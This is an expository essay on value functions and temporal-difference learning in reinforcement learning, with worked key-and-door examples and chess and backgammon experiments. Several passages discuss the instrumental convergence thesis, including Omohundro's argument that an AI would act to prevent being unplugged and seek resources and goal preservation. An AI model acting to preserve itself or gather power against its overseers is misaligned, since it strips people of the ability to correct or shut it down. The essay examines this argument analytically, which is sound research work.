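# Value functions as cached instrumental value in model-free reinforcement learning

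## Rewards, values and planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It receives a numerical reward after each attempt and shifts towards actions that have brought high rewards, without being shown the right action. Rewards often come late. A chess program rewarded only for winning, for example, has to work out which of its forty moves helped it win. Most methods deal with this by learning a *value function*, which gives each situation a number for the reward that tends to follow it. The program can then prefer a situation that brings no reward in itself, such as being a piece ahead, because reward has usually come afterwards.

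Researchers often call these numbers "cached" because the program learned them earlier and looks them up when it acts. Much of the value they record is the value of things as means to an end. This matters for a well-known argument that advanced AI agents with very different goals would seek the same means, including survival and resources. The argument is usually made about agents that think ahead, and it is much less obvious that it applies to an agent that only looks numbers up.

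### The basic quantities

The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the environment is in some *state*, and the agent takes an *action*. The agent then receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. The standard mathematical setting, a Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule, learned or given, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

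The agent's objective is the *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

V(s) is the return that an agent can expect on average if it starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the same thing for an agent that first takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Since the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

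V(s) = E[R + γV(S′)]

Here R is the next reward, S′ is the next state, and E is the average over the policy's choices and the environment's randomness. A state's value is the average next reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway beside a key. Picking up the key and walking to the locked door at the far end bring no reward, but opening the door brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that walks past the key cannot go back for it. For a policy that always uses the key, with γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation gives a value of 1 at the door with key in hand and 0.9 one step earlier, so picking up the key has a Q-value of 0.81. Walking past it has a Q-value of 0. Since neither action brings an immediate reward, the difference is entirely the key's instrumental value. That value depends on the policy as well as the environment, so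 the key has no value to an agent that collects keys but never tries doors.

A state's value usually combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of the states that follow, and it doesn't record how much came from each. In a common textbook example, an agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 but then moves the agent to the bottom row, where it tends to hit the edge, so the square's value is only 8.8. Another gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to a better position, so its value is 5.3. The square between them gives no reward but has a value of 4.4 because of the states it leads to.

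### Two ways to choose an action

The agent in the hallway could make the right choice by planning. To do so, it needs a model of the environment that lets it predict the next state and reward for any action. It uses the model to simulate sequences of actions, and finds that picking up the key, walking to the door and opening it yields a reward of 1, while walking past the key leads to a locked door and no reward. It then takes the first step of the better sequence. A *planner* is an agent that makes its choice when it acts, by searching through predicted consequences.

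Or the agent could compare 0.81 with 0 and take the larger. Nothing in that comparison refers to the door.

An agent can choose actions using Q-values alone. An agent that has stored only V must also know which state each action leads to, so that it can look one step ahead. The textbook program for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, lists the positions that its possible moves would produce and picks the one with the highest stored value. Although it has no model of its opponent and never searches through sequences of moves, it learns to set multi-move traps for a short-sighted opponent.

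Looking up stored values takes little computation, but it makes behaviour inflexible. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, illustrate this with the journey home from work. The habitual route takes no thought, but it fails on the day somebody has promised to stop for toilet paper. Planning can accommodate the errand but takes time and effort. On their account, stored values sit in a look-up table or in a function approximator, today usually a neural network that estimates values for unfamiliar states from its experience of familiar ones. When a road closes, a planner changes one part of its model and the change carries through to every choice that depends on it, whereas an agent with stored values has to relearn them through experience.

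The two methods produce different behaviour, and psychologists have used this to find out which one people rely on. In an experiment that Kool and colleagues review, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet otherwise. There the participant picks an alien, who gives treasure with a probability that drifts slowly over the session. The two methods lead to different choices after a ship lands on its unusual planet and the participant finds treasure. Someone who simply repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, while someone who plans will switch ships, because the other one is more likely to reach that planet. People show a mixture of the two patterns, and they rely heavily on repetition when a second task occupies their working memory.

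Psychologists call these strategies *model-free* and *model-based*, and use the words to describe how a person is choosing. Machine-learning researchers use the same words to describe learning methods. A model-free method does not estimate the probabilities of moving between states or the rewards. The label therefore describes how an agent was trained, not what the agent computes when it acts. A large neural network trained without a model might still learn to predict and compare outcomes because doing so earned reward. Claims about agents that look values up apply to a model-free agent only to the extent that it acts without this kind of search.

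Many systems deliberately combine search with learned values. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a human world champion at Go, searched through possible moves and used learned values to judge the positions it reached, so it didn't have to follow every line of play to the end of the game.

### Doing the work beforehand

Storing values is one case of something more general, which machine-learning researchers call *amortised optimisation*. The contrast is with *direct* optimisation, where a system solves each problem when it meets it. If U(s, a) measures how good action a is in situation s, the two look like this:

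- Direct: for the situation s at hand, search for the a that makes U(s, a) largest.
- Amortised: during training, find the parameters φ of a function f that make U(s, f(s)) largest on average over the training situations. Afterwards, in any situation, output f(s).

The amortised system is so named because it does a large computation once and reuses the result many times with little further computation. For example, an operator can optimise a language model's answer to a question directly by generating many answers, scoring each with a reward model (a network that predicts human approval) and keeping the best one. Alternatively, the operator can train the language model until its single answer tends to score well, which removes the need to generate and compare many answers to each question.

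The amortised version averages only over training situations, so training does not directly constrain what f does elsewhere. Reinforcement learning also has no list of correct answers to fit f to, so the learner has to build its own targets from rewards and its earlier estimates. Temporal-difference learning does this by moving a state's stored value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state.

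The stored result of training need not be a value, either. In actor-critic methods, the critic learns values, which help the actor learn to choose actions. Once training ends, the actor can run alone. The system then no longer uses a value for the key, and retains the key's worth only as a disposition to pick it up.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Philosophers distinguish a thing's *final value*, its worth for its own sake, from its *instrumental value*, its worth as a means to something else. In the hallway, the reward for opening the door roughly corresponds to final value, and the key has instrumental value. The match is loose because reward is a signal that shapes the agent during training, and a trained agent need not represent it or aim at it.

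In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. These include drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condensed the case for self-protection into the claim that a machine that should play good chess, and that plays none once turned off, should try to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the intermediate steps. A chess robot wins no games in a future where it is unplugged, so that future has very low utility, and a robot that maximises expected utility will therefore adopt the subgoal of preventing the unplugging.

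Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name and form. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. But an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one without easy ways of gathering resources may do better not to pursue them.

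The step from facts about the world to claims about an agent assumes that the agent reasons. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he expects an agent with more of this skill to recognise more of its instrumental reasons. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow likewise restates the instrumental convergence thesis as a claim about what instrumental rationality recommends. An agent that compares stored numbers does no means-ends reasoning when it acts. It may still pick up the key, but it does so because of its training, and the usual defence of the thesis does not apply to such an agent.

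The older word "drive" may suit such an agent better. Bostrom thought it misleading because it suggests a psychological tug on the agent's decisions. He pointed out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing taxes serves most people's goals. People file because they can foresee what happens if they don't. A stored value works more like a tug, whether or not the agent feels anything, because it ranks the key above the alternatives without reference to the door.

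For a good planner, means-ends reasoning covers a lot of ground at once. It accounts for the planner's use of familiar means and its discovery of unfamiliar ones, and for why planners with other goals would often settle on the same things. Without the planning, three questions come apart:

1. Does an agent that does not search pursue useful means in situations like those of its training?
2. Do agents trained on different rewards pursue the same means?
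3. Does a single agent find new means when it meets a new situation?

The hallway example makes it plausible that the answer to question 1 is yes, provided that the agent has tried the key often enough for its values to settle. Whether different agents would come to value the same things is a separate question, because each value function is specific to one reward and one policy. An agent whose reward lies in a cellar behind the same door would also come to value the key, but an agent whose reward lies on the near side of the door would not. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an action convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives. It gives the example of Atari video games, where avoiding death in the game helps both an agent trying to finish and one rewarded for satisfying curiosity. The paper also defines a measure, POWER,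 of how well an agent can do from a given state across many reward functions, though its theorems concern agents that already act optimally.

Suppose a plastic keycard, which the agent has never encountered, replaces the key. A planner will pick up the card at once if its model includes the fact that cards open doors. A table of stored values has only the initial value its designers set for the card. A neural network will produce a value that depends on how closely the card resembles, in the network's internal representation, things that led to reward before.

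## How temporal-difference learning passes value from a reward to its means

Temporal-difference (TD) learning improves each estimate by comparing it with the next one. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains the idea with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecaster puts the chance at 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, a TD method raises its prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. A conventional method waits until Saturday and compares every earlier prediction with the actual weather. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 already used its evaluation of each position to correct its evaluation of the one before. Sutton turned this into a general method and gave the first convergence proofs.

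### The update rules

The simplest version, TD(0), learns V for a fixed policy. It makes one *backup* after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent has just moved from state s to state s′ and received the reward r. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old V(s). The *learning rate* α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, determines how far V(s) moves, and γ is the discount factor. The sum r + γV(s′) is the *target*, and the bracket is the *TD error*, the gap between the target and the old estimate. If s′ ends the episode, V(s′) counts as 0.

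The target is a single sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. With α = 1, the new value is the latest target. A smaller α averages over many targets, which reduces the noise from individual samples.

The target contains V(s′), which is itself an estimate and may be wrong. Rewards keep this from being circular. In *Giraffe*, an account of a chess program that taught itself to evaluate positions, Lai (2015) points out that if no position had a fixed score, a program could make its successive predictions agree perfectly by giving every position the same value. Wins, losses and draws prevent this because their scores are fixed. All the value in the system comes from such fixed scores and spreads backwards from them.

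Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does the same for actions:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the action the agent took in s, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The target therefore assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, even if it then does something else. This is why Sutton and Barto (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, class Q-learning as *off-policy*, meaning it learns the values of one policy while the agent follows another. The maximum can also make the target include the value of keeping a choice open. When Q is a finite table, it converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule.

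Both rules use the next state that actually occurred, and neither contains the probability of reaching s′. Common outcomes still count for more because they occur more often.

### Four trips through the key

In a variant of the hallway, the agent gives something up if it takes the key. At the start it can leave by an exit, which pays 2 and ends the episode, or take the key, which pays 0. With the key in hand, it walks to the door, which also pays 0, and then opens the door, which pays 10 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let all values start at 0. Q-learning then produces these values over four episodes in which the agent takes the key:

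| After episode | Q(take key) | Q(walk to door) | Q(open door) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first episode, only the last step produces an error. Opening the door has a stored value of 0 and a target of 10, so its value moves halfway, to 5. The update for walking to the door changes nothing because it happens earlier, when opening the door still has a value of 0.

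In the second episode, the target for walking to the door is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and its value moves halfway there, to 2.25. The key's value stays at zero until the third episode, when its target is 0.9 × 2.25 and its value rises to 1.01. By the fourth episode, the value of walking to the door is 4.5, so the key's target is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 and its value moves halfway from 1.01 to 4.05, reaching 2.53.

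That is more than 2, the highest the exit's value can reach if it also starts at 0, so an agent that takes the action with the largest Q-value will now take the key. The key's stored value is still less than a third of its limit, but the choice depends only on which value is larger. Each backup connected an action only with the next one, so no single backup connected the key with the reward of 10.

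But something other than the key's value has to make the agent take those four trips. If the agent always takes the action with the larger Q-value and happens to use the exit first, the exit's value rises to 1 while the key's stays at 0, and the agent never tries the key. The usual remedy is to have the agent sometimes act at random. If it chooses at random in one episode out of ten and otherwise takes the exit, half of its random choices will be the key, so four trips take about 80 episodes on average. Another remedy is to start all the values high, say at 10. Using the exit once lowers its value to 6, so the agent tries the key next. The key's value also falls, but only towards 8.1, so the agent keeps choosing the key.

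The limit also depends on the discount factor γ and on how far away the reward is. Since the reward comes two steps after the key, the key's limit is 10γ², which exceeds 2 only if γ is above about 0.45. With γ at 0.9, the key would still beat the exit with 15 unrewarded steps before the reward, but not with 16. If the door opened only one time in four, and the episode ended either way, the key's value would settle around 2.03. The agent would then be almost indifferent between a certain 2 and a delayed one-in-four chance of 10, and the difference in delay and risk could not be recovered from the two values.

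### Spreading credit faster

TD(0) is slow because the effect of the reward travels back only one step per episode. Sutton noticed that a program could avoid this by saving the episode and doing the backups in reverse order. In the key example, after one trip, the value of opening the door rises to 5, the value of walking to the door rises to 2.25 because its backup uses that 5, and the value of taking the key rises to 1.01. The value of taking the key passes that of the exit on the second trip instead of the fourth. But the program has to wait until the episode ends to learn, instead of learning at every step.

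*Eligibility traces* provide much of the same benefit while the episode is still running. Each state or action the agent passes through leaves a trace, a number that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every later step, where λ (lambda) is a parameter between 0 and 1. When a TD error occurs, every earlier value changes in proportion to its trace, so recent choices get more of the credit. With λ = 0.8, the traces on the first trip are 1 for opening the door, 0.72 for walking to it and 0.52 for taking the key. The error of 10 at the door therefore raises the key's value by 0.5 × 10 × 0.52, or about 2.6, so the key's value exceeds the exit's after a single trip.

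Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0). With λ = 1, every earlier choice gets full credit for the eventual outcome, apart from discounting, which amounts to learning from whole returns.

In Sutton's experiments, learning only from the actual outcome (λ = 1) gave the least accurate predictions. He used a random walk over seven states in a row, which started in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it reached an end. The task was to predict, from each state, the chance of finishing on the right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared several settings of λ. When the program went through each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest errors and λ = 1 the largest. When it went through each set only once, λ = 1 was still the worst, but the best setting was around 0.3, because TD(0) had too little time to spread its values.

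Lai gives a practical reason to expect this in games. A player can lose a game through one blunder even if every other move was good. A program that learns from the result alone penalizes all its moves, whereas under TD learning the large error occurs where the evaluation suddenly drops.

### From a stored number to an immediate preference

With Q-values, the agent at the start simply compares 8.1 with 2 and takes the key, as it did in the original hallway.

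Actor-critic methods produce the preference less directly. The critic learns V by TD(0), and the actor holds a probability for each action. After each step, a positive TD error raises the probability of the action the agent just took, and a negative error lowers it.

Suppose the actor is equally likely to choose the key and the exit, and the critic's values have settled for that policy. Holding the key has a value of 9, so taking it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The start has a value halfway between 8.1 and 2, which is 5.05. The TD error after each choice is then:

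- Take the key: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 5.05 = 3.05
- Leave by the exit: 2 − 5.05 = −3.05

The action that gives no reward becomes more likely, and the action that gives a reward of 2 becomes less likely. This happens immediately, before the agent has gone near the door.

The size of the change depends on the actor's form. A common form keeps a score H for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to e^H. After action a, its score rises by βδ(1 − π(a)), where δ is the TD error, π(a) is the action's current probability, and β is the actor's own learning rate. Every other action's score falls by βδ times its own probability. With β = 0.1, choosing the key once raises its probability from 50 to about 58 per cent.

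The critic has to learn before any of this can happen. On the agent's first trip, the critic gives no value to holding the key, so taking the key produces no positive error and the actor has no reason to favour it. Much later, when the agent takes the key almost every time, the value of the start climbs towards 8.1 and the error at the key shrinks towards 0. The signal that created the preference has then disappeared, while the preference remains in the actor. (Some methods leave out the critic and train the actor on whole returns.)

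### In what sense this is planning done beforehand

A planner with a correct model would predict a reward of 10 at the door, discount it twice and get 8.1. Q-learning reaches the same number because its values stop changing, on average, only when they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which the planner also solves. The agent does this calculation one backup at a time, using real steps instead of imagined ones, and stores only the result. If the door later stops giving the reward, the stored value stays at 8.1 until new backups lower it.

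Sutton proved a more exact result for a fixed policy. Suppose the agent goes over a fixed batch of recorded episodes again and again, and on each pass adds up all the TD(0) changes before applying them together. The values eventually settle at those implied by the *maximum-likelihood model* of the data, the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. Its probabilities are the recorded frequencies. If the agent left a state ten times and reached the door on seven of those times, the model gives the door a probability of 0.7.

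A short calculation shows why. Once the values have settled, the changes for each state must cancel out. Over all the recorded visits to s, therefore,

Σ[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] = 0

Dividing by the number of visits gives

V(s) = average r + γ × average V(s′)

This is the Bellman equation again, with recorded averages in place of true expectations. TD(0) gets the same values as an agent that built the model by counting and then solved it, but without storing any transition probabilities.

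Temporal-difference learning can give value to a state that has never been followed by a reward, which a simple picture of habit would miss. *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on model-free prediction, gives an example with two states, A and B, eight episodes and no discounting. One episode goes from A to B and earns nothing. The other seven begin in B, and six of them earn a reward of 1. The value of B is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. A method that averages whole returns gives A a value of 0, since the only episode through A earned nothing. Repeated TD(0) gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B the one time it occurred.

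The same thing can happen with the key. Suppose that some recordings end when the agent picks up the key, and others begin with the key in hand and show the agent opening the door. Repeated backups will give taking the key a value of 8.1, although the agent has never taken the key and then received the reward. Stored values can therefore combine experience from different occasions, an ability that is also part of what makes planning useful. But every piece of that experience has to be in the recordings, so this would not help the agent with the unfamiliar keycard.

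Sutton argues that joining up experience in this way usually gives better estimates. He imagines a player who knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90 per cent of the time. In one game, the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from it to the bad one, and wins anyway. Learning from the result would mark the unfamiliar position as winning, whereas a TD method would mark it as bad. The TD method is correct if the bad position loses 90 per cent of the time however the player got there.

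That condition can fail, as Sutton also points out. If the bad position always wins when the unfamiliar one came before it, a TD method may do worse than one that learns from results, because it bases the unfamiliar position's value on the bad one's average record. This matters a good deal for tools and resources. Suppose the agent can walk to the door with or without the key, and its description of the situation leaves out what it is carrying. If it takes the key half the time, opening the door gives a reward of 10 in half the episodes and has a value of about 5. Walking to the door then has a value of 4.5, and taking the key and leaving it behind both have values of about 4.05, so the key gets no credit. Learning from whole returns would have given 8.1 for taking it and 0 for leaving it. Under TD(0), a means gets a value of its own only if the states that follow show that the agent has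 it.

The batch result has several other limits:

- It holds when each state has its own entry in a table, or when the features describing the states are independent enough to allow the same freedom. It also needs a small learning rate and episodes that eventually end.
- It concerns a fixed policy. An agent that acts on its values changes its policy as it learns, and so changes the data that it collects.
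- The model it refers to is the best fit to the batch, which may be a poor guide to the world if the batch is small.

Even with a fixed policy, the batch may misrepresent how often the policy takes each action. Suppose the policy takes the key half the time, but by chance three of four recorded episodes go through the key. Batch TD(0) weights actions by their frequency in the data, so it estimates the value of the start as about 6.6 instead of 5.05. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) corrects this by weighting each update by the policy's probability for the action divided by the action's frequency in the batch. Here the episodes through the key would count two-thirds as much and the episode through the exit twice as much, which brings the estimate back to 5.05. On three test problems, the correction gave more accurate values than ordinary TD(0).

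Guarantees weaken further when the agent estimates values with a function instead of storing them in a table. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver note in *KnightCap*, their paper on a chess program, that TD learning with a linear function (a weighted sum of features) converges to nearly the best available weights if the agent's actions do not depend on those weights. There is no such guarantee for non-linear functions, such as neural networks, or for agents that use their learned values to choose actions. Most systems of practical interest fall into one or both groups, so the evidence about them has to come from experiments.

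### What chess programs learned to pay for pieces

Chess is a good test because extra pieces are only a means of winning. Beginners nevertheless learn point values for the pieces, usually 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

Beal and Smith (1997) asked whether a program could find such piece values by TD learning. Smith (1999) describes the experiment in detail in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*. The program evaluated a position by adding up the values of the pieces on one side and subtracting those on the other. Each of the five types of piece had one adjustable value, which started at 1. A function then converted the total into a predicted probability of winning. With the values from one run, for example, a lead of two pawns gave a probability of 0.77.

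The program then played against itself, with some randomness in its choice among equally good moves so that the games would differ. It knew the rules but saw no expert games and played no skilled opponents. After each game it adjusted its piece values, using the differences between successive predictions and a λ of 0.95. Captures earned no reward. Smith made five runs of 10,000 games each and averaged the values over the last 2,000 games of each run. With the pawn set to 1, the results were:

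| Piece | Usual price | Range over five runs | Mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 2.56–3.01 | 2.72 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.13–3.62 | 3.38 |
| Rook | 5 | 4.57–5.29 | 4.97 |
| Queen | 9 | 11.00–12.76 | 11.49 |

In the run that Smith plots, the ranking of the pieces by value emerged within a few hundred games. The learned values are close to the usual ones, except for the queen's, which was higher in every run. In matches between two copies of the program, the copy using the learned values consistently scored well over half the points against the copy using the usual values.

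TD learning can therefore turn a reward for winning into values for the means of winning. The experiment is less informative about how an agent identifies those means, because Beal and Smith had already decided that the program would count only pieces, which left it to learn five piece values. In later work, they had the program learn separate values for each type of piece on different squares, again from self-play but this time starting from zero.

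The learned piece values also depend on how the player plays. Smith reports that the program failed to learn piece values from entirely random play, as one would expect if an extra rook, like the key, has little value to a player who doesn't use it. However, Smith found that shallow searches during training were enough to learn effective values.

The main experiment with KnightCap, a chess program built by Baxter and colleagues, began with the piece values already set: 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen. The program therefore did not learn these values from scratch, although it is sometimes mentioned as a second case of learned piece values. Every other feature in its evaluation function started at zero. KnightCap played people and other programs on an internet chess server and adjusted its values after its games. Its rating rose from 1650, the level of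 a fair club player, to 2150, about master level, in three days and 308 games. It added values for features such as castling and doubled pawns (two pawns of the same colour on one file, usually a weakness), which also matter as means to winning, though less obviously than an extra queen.

Baxter and colleagues also tried a harder start, with every piece worth the same as a pawn. The rating rose only from about 1250 to about 1550 in more than 1,000 games, and they could not tell whether the values would eventually have become good. Opponents also mattered. A version that began with the standard piece values but learned only by playing itself scored 11 per cent against the version that had learned online. Chess has no dice, so a program playing itself tends to repeat similar games and never meets many of the positions a strong opponent would force on it.

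Both programs searched through moves and replies, during learning as well as play. Beal and Smith's program looked four *plies* ahead in these runs (a ply is one move by one side). While learning, the programs took their predictions from the positions at the end of the best line the search had found. A program could therefore find a capture three plies away by searching, but it valued the captured piece using a stored value, since the win that the piece might bring usually lay far beyond the end of the search. The programs are good evidence that TD learning stores instrumental value, but they did not act on stored values alone.

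### Playing with little or no search

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro developed TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. In its original form, it considered each position it could reach with the current dice roll and moved to the one with the best stored value, without considering the opponent's replies. Lai describes this as no search, while Baxter and colleagues call it a one-ply search. According to Lai, the program reached master level after about 1.5 million games.

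TD-Gammon's success may not generalise to other problems. The dice force the program to explore, and small changes to a backgammon position usually change its value only slightly, which suits a neural network. The original program also had room to improve, since later versions that searched three plies played significantly better.

Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *TDLeaf(λ)*, measured the gain from deeper search in a similar network, LGammon, which played well above the average level on a backgammon server. They compared the moves it chose when searching one ply and two. The two-ply search picked a different move in 24 per cent of positions and gained a quarter of a point per game, a significant margin in backgammon. In the other 76 per cent, the stored values led to the same move without the extra search.

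They then tested whether the values would improve if training took the search into account. They trained two copies of the network for another 50,000 games with two-ply search, then played each copy against the original for 1,600 games, with both sides searching two plies. Neither copy was measurably better. Ordinary TD learning seems to have already found values about as good as this network could use at that depth.

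Early attempts to repeat this in other games were less successful. A 1990s attempt to learn Go the same way reached only a low standard of play, which Lai attributes to the game's complexity and the need to look ahead. In chess, one exchange of pieces can overturn an evaluation, so a network that evaluates a position without searching must infer from the arrangement of the pieces what a search would find by trying the moves.

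Lai's own program, Giraffe, later used one network to evaluate positions and another to estimate, without looking ahead, how likely each legal move was to be the best. The best move was among the second network's top three 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for three moves picked at random, in positions with about 35 legal moves on average. Giraffe used these estimates to decide which lines to search more deeply, and with that search it played at about the level of an International Master.

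## When keeping options open acquires a stored value

A key is useful for what lies behind one door, but some states are useful because they let the agent choose later, when it knows more. This extra value is called *option value*. A planner can calculate it by working out what it would do in each case that might arise. Depending on its training, a Q-learning agent can store the same value in its estimates and keep a choice open without considering what the choice is for.

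### The maximum inside the backup

Suppose an agent starts in a hall between two rooms, A and B. One room holds a reward of 1, with an equal chance for each. After the agent's first action, a sign visible from everywhere lights up to show which room has the reward. The agent can enter a room straight away or wait in the hall. Once it enters a room, it cannot leave, and it needs one more action to search the room.

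An agent that commits to a room searches it on the second action and finds the reward half the time. An agent that waits enters the right room on the second action and always finds the reward on the third. With γ = 0.9, committing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and waiting is worth 0.9² = 0.81.

Q-learning reaches the 0.81 through ordinary backups. Searching the right room has a value of 1. When the sign in the hall shows A, entering A is therefore worth 0.9 and entering B is worth 0. When it shows B, the two values swap. The backup for waiting takes the larger value in the next state, which is 0.9 in either case, and discounts it to 0.81.

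The order of the two operations matters. Q-learning takes a maximum in each state that follows, and the averaging happens afterwards, as the agent meets those states over many episodes. An agent that had to name one room for both signs would average first, and either room would come to 0.45. In symbols:

E[max Q(S′, a)] ≥ max E[Q(S′, a)]

The left side is 0.9 here and the right side is 0.45. The left side can never be smaller, because the best action in each state does at least as well there as any action fixed in advance. The two sides are equal if the same action is best in every state that might follow, in which case the later choice has no option value. In this example, the later choice accounts for half of the 0.81.

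Each further option adds less value. In an example from Turner and colleagues, rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a single option is worth 1/2 on average and the better of two is worth 2/3. A third option would raise the average best reward only to 3/4.

When a learning rule has no maximum, the value it learns for waiting depends on how the agent uses the sign. If the actor in an actor-critic method enters a random room whatever the sign shows, the critic values waiting at 0.405, less than it values committing. Waiting becomes more valuable than committing only when the actor follows the sign more than about 56 per cent of the time, and the actor has to learn to do this before it stops waiting altogether.

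### Changing one condition at a time

Small changes to the example can remove the advantage of waiting:

| Condition | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| As described, with γ = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Reward always in A | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Sign lit from the start | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Agent cannot see the sign | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Agent has never entered B after waiting | 0.45 | 0.405 |
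| Episode ends after two actions | 0.45 | 0 |

Waiting has the higher value when γ² is greater than γ/2, so the discount factor γ has to exceed 0.5. This threshold is lower when a guess is less likely to succeed. With ten equally likely rooms, a guess succeeds one time in ten, so γ only has to exceed 0.1. With two rooms and γ at 0.9, it is worth waiting up to six steps for the sign.

If the reward is always in A during training, the agent has nothing to learn from the sign, and waiting only delays the reward. Waiting is better only when the probability that the reward is in the likelier room is below γ. With γ = 0.9, the agent would commit to a room once it was more than 90 per cent sure the reward was there.

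Varying the reward between episodes makes waiting valuable only if the agent doesn't know at its first move which outcome will be rewarded, but finds out in time for a later move. If the sign is lit from the start, the reward still varies, but the agent can walk straight to the right room and has no use for a later choice. This matters for agents trained on many tasks, because the task is often clear from the beginning of each episode.

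An agent that cannot observe the sign has one entry for the hall where it needs two. In that entry, each room's value is 0.45, the average over cases where the room was right and cases where it was wrong. Taking the maximum after this averaging does not help, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, the value of a guess made one step later.

**Exploration.** A means keeps its initial value if the agent never tries it, and the same is true of each later use of an option. Suppose the agent has waited many times and has learned to enter A when the sign shows A, but has never entered B when the sign shows B. The best value in the hall is then 0.9 half the time and 0 the other half, so waiting has a stored value of 0.405, which is lower than the value of committing. An agent that always chooses the action with the larger stored value will now stop waiting, and will never learn the value of entering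 B when the sign shows B. An option may therefore need several successful routes to gain its value, whereas the key needed only one.

If the episode ends after two actions, an agent that waits enters the right room just as time runs out, so waiting has no value. Some proposals for safer training use short episodes for this reason.

But the effect depends on how the learning rule handles the end of an episode. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish time limits that belong to the task from those that researchers impose only to give the agent more varied experience. When the limit isn't part of the task, they recommend that the last backup still include the discounted value of the state where the episode stopped. This would restore the full 0.81 in the two-room example, even though no episode lasts long enough for an agent that waits to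 collect the reward. An agent that commits and guesses correctly also ends up in the correct room with the sign lit, and learns that searching there gives a reward of 1. When an episode of waiting stops in that state, its last backup includes that value.

Pardo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot. Trained in episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Stored values can therefore reflect benefits well beyond the end of the longest training episode.

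They also found an error in the other direction. On a small grid with two goals, each move gave a reward of −1 and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that could not observe the time remaining always set off for the nearest goal, even from squares too far away to reach it. Its value estimates averaged backups made with time to spare and backups made on the last step, so moving toward the goal kept some value even where the agent could not reach it in time. An agent could likewise overvalue an option it no longer has time to use.

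Most real cases lie between the rows of the table. With γ at 0.9, waiting has the higher value as long as it pays off more than about 56 per cent of the time, whether it fails because the sign is sometimes wrong or because episodes sometimes end early without warning.

### Choices that only look valuable

The same maximum can also overvalue a choice. Early estimates contain random errors, and the largest of several estimates often has a positive error. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate and uses that estimate as the action's value. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes how backups then carry the overestimate to earlier actions, which can create a feedback loop.

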